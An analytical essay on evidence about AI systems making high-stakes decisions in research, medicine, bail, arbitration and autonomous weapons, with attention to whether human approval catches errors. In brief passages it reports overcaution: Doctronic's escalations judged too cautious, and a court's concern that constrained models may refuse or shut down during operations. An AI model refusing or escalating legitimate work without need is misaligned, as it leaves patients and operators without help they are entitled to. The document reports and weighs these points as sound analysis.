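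The one advantage of uniformity is that the developer can correct a known mistake in every clinic at once, whereas retraining a thousand doctors takes years. Whether that outweighs the danger depends largely on how soon people notice the errors.

### Tasks without an answer key

All of these measurements need someone to decide whether the system was right. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical proofs because proofs are easy to grade automatically, but hiring decisions are too hard to grade at that scale.

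*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If this is right, success in mathematics and programming is a poor guide to how well AI will make most high-stakes decisions.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on an experiment in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's results as if they were conference submissions.

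The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs finished with time left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

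This was more a failure of judgement than of skill, and poor judgement is what worries people about delegation. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison, and the original researchers had spent months on them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it was tested on one of the questions, but both models are now out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan worked on both this experiment and the Princeton reliability study, so neither independently supports their view.

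The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same progress in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, because answers in mathematics are easy to check.
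- AI research also has results that are easy to check, such as how well a new model predicts text it has not been trained on.
- AI will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers, and will compress years of progress into one.
- Better methods of learning are general, so the resulting systems will improve at everything, including tasks that are hard to check.

There is some evidence for the early steps. Patel cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Patel also responds to the experiment with the two papers, arguing that AI companies mainly want methods that measurably work, so a system that tries thousands of candidates could speed up research even if it couldn't write an original paper.

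The last step is much less certain. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), one critic objects that turning a vague goal into something measurable is most of the work. Patel replies that general ability shows up in many measurable ways, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that the network design behind today's language models was invented for translation but also works for images. This is a fair reason to expect some transfer, but it doesn't show that a system trained this way would know what to do about Tom, a case in which even a good manager may never find out whether the decision was right.

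The two sides agree more about the present than their conclusions suggest. Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Other forecasts vary widely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

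Even the most optimistic of these forecasts is about ability. A hospital that got an expert-level system in 2030 would still need to know how often and how badly it fails on rare patients, and finding out would take as many trials as it does now.

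## What have medicine, law and the military found when AI systems decide?

Trials on that scale are rare, because hospitals, courts and armies nearly always keep a person between an AI system and the people it affects. Most of their evidence is therefore about systems that advise, or that act once somebody approves. It still shows how AI compares with the people who decide now, and whether requiring a person's approval improves decisions.

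### Doctors and models on the same cases

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies of how well generative AI diagnoses illness. The studies were published between June 2018 and June 2024, and most tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. On average, the models were right 52.1% of the time. They scored 15.8 percentage points below expert physicians and about the same as non-expert physicians.

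"About level" is a loose estimate, because the 95% interval runs from the models doing 14.5 points better than non-experts to 15.7 points worse. Only 17 of the 83 studies included physicians, and Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the 83 as having a high risk of bias, mainly because they used few cases or because the cases might have been in the models' training data. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out that most of the studies also didn't report their prompts in a standard way. The 52% is best read as a result for older models.

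Newer systems have done much better. In 2025 Tao Tu and colleagues at Google published a randomised comparison of their diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played patients in 159 invented cases by text chat, without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor was replying. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The actors preferred it on 25 of 26 measures, most of them about communication. Doctors seldom consult by text chat, though, so the format gave AMIE an advantage.

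Some comparisons handicap the doctors much more. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2025 that their system solved about 80% of a set of difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them look anything up or ask a colleague, as they could in a hospital.

Records of real patients are a better test. In 2025, Peter Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with two attending physicians on records from a Boston emergency department. Given only the information available when patients arrived, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds of cases, and the physicians in about half. This is good evidence that a model can beat doctors at diagnosing from a written record, but the physicians saw only the record, and a doctor on duty can also look at the patient.

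Someone had to ask the right questions to produce that record. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public a description of an illness and asked what it might be and where to seek help. Given the full description directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Many of those consulting the models left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion. The models were old (GPT-4o was one), but the failure was in the conversation, which a diagnosis exam doesn't test.

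Two large studies have tested AI in ordinary care. In one, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked some clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others, as judged by independent physicians. The study found no clear difference in whether patients got better. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run the study.

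The other is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. In one group, a predictive model scored each scan and decided whether one radiologist or two would read it, which was the only decision it made alone. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. The AI group had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appear between screenings, against 1.76 in the comparison group, and its radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

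### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah goes further by letting a state office waive particular rules for a year while a company tests an AI product under supervision. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic began the first prescription pilot in December 2025 with 190 common drugs. The system may only renew what a human doctor has already prescribed, and the list excludes painkillers, injectable drugs and drugs for attention deficit disorder.

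Those limits remove much of what makes prescribing hard. The original doctor has already worked out which drug should help, so the system needs less causal reasoning. Few patients have a reason to lie, because the limits exclude drugs that people resell. The system mainly has to find out what has changed since the last visit, such as a new side effect or supplement that the patient may not think to mention.

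In the pilot's first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Doctronic was still in this phase seven months after launch, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described its early results. So in the best-known case of AI prescribing, the AI was not yet making the final decision.

The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a doctor, and reviewers judged 31% of the escalations too cautious. At those rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 renewals that the first doctor wouldn't approve without more information and about 87 unnecessary escalations. A second doctor then looked at the disputed renewals. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

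The 97% figure is generous because asking more doctors can only raise it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a more useful way to describe the result. That level of agreement is a sensible standard for a first phase, but it can't reveal mistakes that doctors and the system share or show how patients fared.

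After about three months, regulators had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

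In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot at once (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That is a good answer about the first phase, but the board was also worried about later phases. The state has since required Doctronic to complete 250 renewals in each group of drugs before moving on, instead of 250 in total. Regulators have also taken a headache drug (butalbital) and a heart-rhythm drug (flecainide) off the list.

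In October 2026 Utah began its first pilot in which an AI system may issue new prescriptions, not just renew old ones. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Nolla Health's service treats acne from $4.99 a month. The patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It has to turn away or refer anyone who is under 18 or pregnant, or whose acne is severe. The stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

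| Stage | What the AI may do | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Propose a prescription | Two physicians independently approve each one before it is sent |
| Up to 500 patients | Issue prescriptions directly | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | Issue prescriptions directly | Physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or escalation |

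To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events. The pilot has no known results yet. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, as reported in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

Even if 600 patients had no serious event, the true rate could still be one in 200. That uncertainty hardly matters for acne creams, which are unlikely to cause a serious reaction whoever prescribes them, but it is far too large for blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is more reluctant to test uses where a mistake could do serious or lasting harm. That is wise, but it means the pilots will produce plenty of evidence about easy prescriptions and little about high-stakes ones.

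Responsibility for mistakes is only partly settled. A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company, Nolla, to disclaim liability for harm. The health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided how far the company behind an AI is responsible, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case. Another law professor, Sara Gerke, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that federal rules may require approval of the software as a medical device.

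### Bail and the people judges never released

In a bail decision, a judge chooses whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision looks easier to grade than a prescription, because the court records whether a released defendant turns up. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a predictive model on the records of defendants in New York City and compared its choices with those of judges.

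Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed some defendants because of something that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If so, those defendants are riskier than released ones with identical records, and a model trained on released defendants will underestimate their risk. This is the same confounding problem as in the hospital records.

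Kleinberg and colleagues got around the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges who get similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know what all 90 did after release, so they can have the model choose the ten riskiest and treat those ten as jailed. That leaves 80, the same number as the strict judge released. If 16 of the strict judge's 80 missed court but only 12 of the model's 80 did, the model chose better.

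The model chose better than New York's judges. In the researchers' simulations, it could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. The simulated figures depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, but the comparison using lenient judges does not depend on it and also favoured the model.

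This was an impressive result for a simple kind of AI, and it is evidence against the idea that a system must understand people to make better decisions about them. But the result came from a simulation, and no court let the model decide. Judges may also care about factors the model didn't include, such as whether a defendant will lose their job if jailed. The study is old, and it tested a predictive model, not a language model.

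### A judge that ignores sympathy

Most legal decisions have no later outcome, such as a missed court date, to show whether the judge was right, so researchers can instead test whether irrelevant facts change the decision. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran did this in *Judge AI* (2025) by giving GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment.

The case was an appeal by someone convicted of helping to commit war crimes. Different versions varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the conviction. By the usual legal standard, judges should follow precedent regardless of sympathy, but sympathy influenced these judges and precedent barely did. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked.

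A 2026 follow-up gave GPT-5 a case about which state's law applied to a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges did so about half the time.

Whether this makes the model a better judge depends on what judges are for. If sympathy is a bias, a defendant whom nobody likes would do better with GPT-4o. But sympathy can also be a sign that the rule gives an unjust result in this case, and experienced judges may have learned when to bend it, which fits DeVita's point that people are sometimes right to break a rule. The experiments can't settle this question, because they count following the law as correct. They also involved only two invented cases, with no lawyers who had spent years learning which arguments sway the model.

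AI systems have come closest to deciding real disputes in arbitration, where the parties accept a private decision instead of going to court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no witnesses, provided both parties agree to use it. The system, which the association built using more than 1,500 past construction decisions, reads the documents, summarises each side's claims and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the decision.

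The narrow scope is sensible because, without witnesses, the system doesn't have to judge whether somebody is lying, although each side still chooses which documents to submit. Consent also matters because mistakes are hard to reverse: US courts can overturn an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds. There is no known public comparison of the system's drafts with decisions that human arbitrators reached on their own.

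Some arbitrators may be using AI less openly. In 2025 a customer of the games company Valve asked a US court to throw out an arbitration decision, alleging that the arbitrator had handed part of the work to ChatGPT. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline from the same year tells arbitrators not to give up their decision-making power to AI. The rule is hard to enforce because readers can't tell from a signed decision whether the arbitrator checked a model's draft or signed it unread.

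### The dispute over autonomous weapons

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. US policy does not ban such weapons, but a Defense Department directive revised in 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems from this approval, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, where a person might react too slowly.

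Choosing human targets draws on all of the disputed abilities, while shooting down a missile draws on few of them. The weapon has to distinguish a fighter from someone who is surrendering, predict what else a strike will destroy, and account for an enemy who disguises soldiers as civilians. No known public test compares a leading language model with soldiers at this task.

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, writing that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The company also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but on grounds of rights. Its objection to the weapons may not be permanent. Amodei accepted that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not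 accept the offer.

The statement included no failure rates, so outsiders can't check how far short the models fall. But the company was arguing against a use of its own product, and its refusal was expensive. The statement is therefore more credible than a developer's claim that its model is ready.

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* quotes its spokesman Sean Parnell, who denied that it wanted autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" and said that no company would dictate how it makes operational decisions. In their stated positions, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about what current models should do than about who gets to set the limit.

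After the refusal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic repeated in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that using current models in this way would endanger American troops and civilians, and promised to go to court. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

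The courts have since split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The dissenting judge, quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), argued that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law was written for.

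Both sides are therefore making claims about the model's reliability, but Anthropic fears that it will attack when it shouldn't, while the department fears that it will refuse when it should act. Making a model more willing to obey could reduce mistaken refusals but increase mistaken attacks. Neither court decided how often either failure would happen.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse judged a rehearing likely, because the same court has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the government (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.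 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). There is no known decision on the request.

### Does human approval help?

Utah's regulators, the arbitration association and the Pentagon all rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, but people often miss them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

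Experience helped, but not enough to make approval a reliable safeguard. Grawitch (2026), in *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right*, argues that a fluent answer looks expert to anyone who lacks the knowledge to spot what is missing. If so, approval is least useful in a rural clinic with no specialist, where AI could otherwise do the most good.

Time pressure makes it harder for people to catch a system's mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had wrongly classified the plane as an enemy missile, and the crew had little time to question it. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a human target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, although they knew the system was wrong in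 roughly 10% of cases. That would be too little time to investigate who the person was. The Israeli military disputed the account.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors mostly didn't use the better answers available to them. However, the researchers had written the prompt for GPT-4's solo run carefully and had given the doctors no training.

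Judges' overrides are just as unimpressive. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When the judges overrode it, 90% did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat it, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic events than other judges did. A court might do better to let only those judges override the algorithm, but it would first need enough cases to identify them.

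In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If that holds for newer systems, human approval will become less useful for accuracy as models improve, although a hospital might still want it so that someone is accountable for the decision.

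Counting mistakes can be misleading here, because human approval may be worth having even when it increases them. Suppose a system approves 1,000 painkiller requests, 20 of them wrongly. A doctor who checks them catches half of the wrong approvals but also refuses 3% of the 980 requests that were rightly approved. That leaves 10 wrong approvals and about 29 wrong refusals, or 39 mistakes, up from 20. With the same costs for painkillers as before ($5,000 for a wrong approval and $100 for a wrong refusal), the total harm still falls from $100,000 to about $53,000. For a drug that patients can't safely go without, the same doctor's checks could increase the total harm.

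The doctor's two error rates therefore matter as much as the system's, and agreement rates don't measure them. If physicians in Utah agree with 95% of an AI's prescriptions, the AI may be very good or the physicians may be approving whatever they see. Having two physicians review each case independently helps a little, but both still start from the AI's proposal. A better check would be to mix deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the physicians catch, with a safeguard to stop any from reaching a patient.
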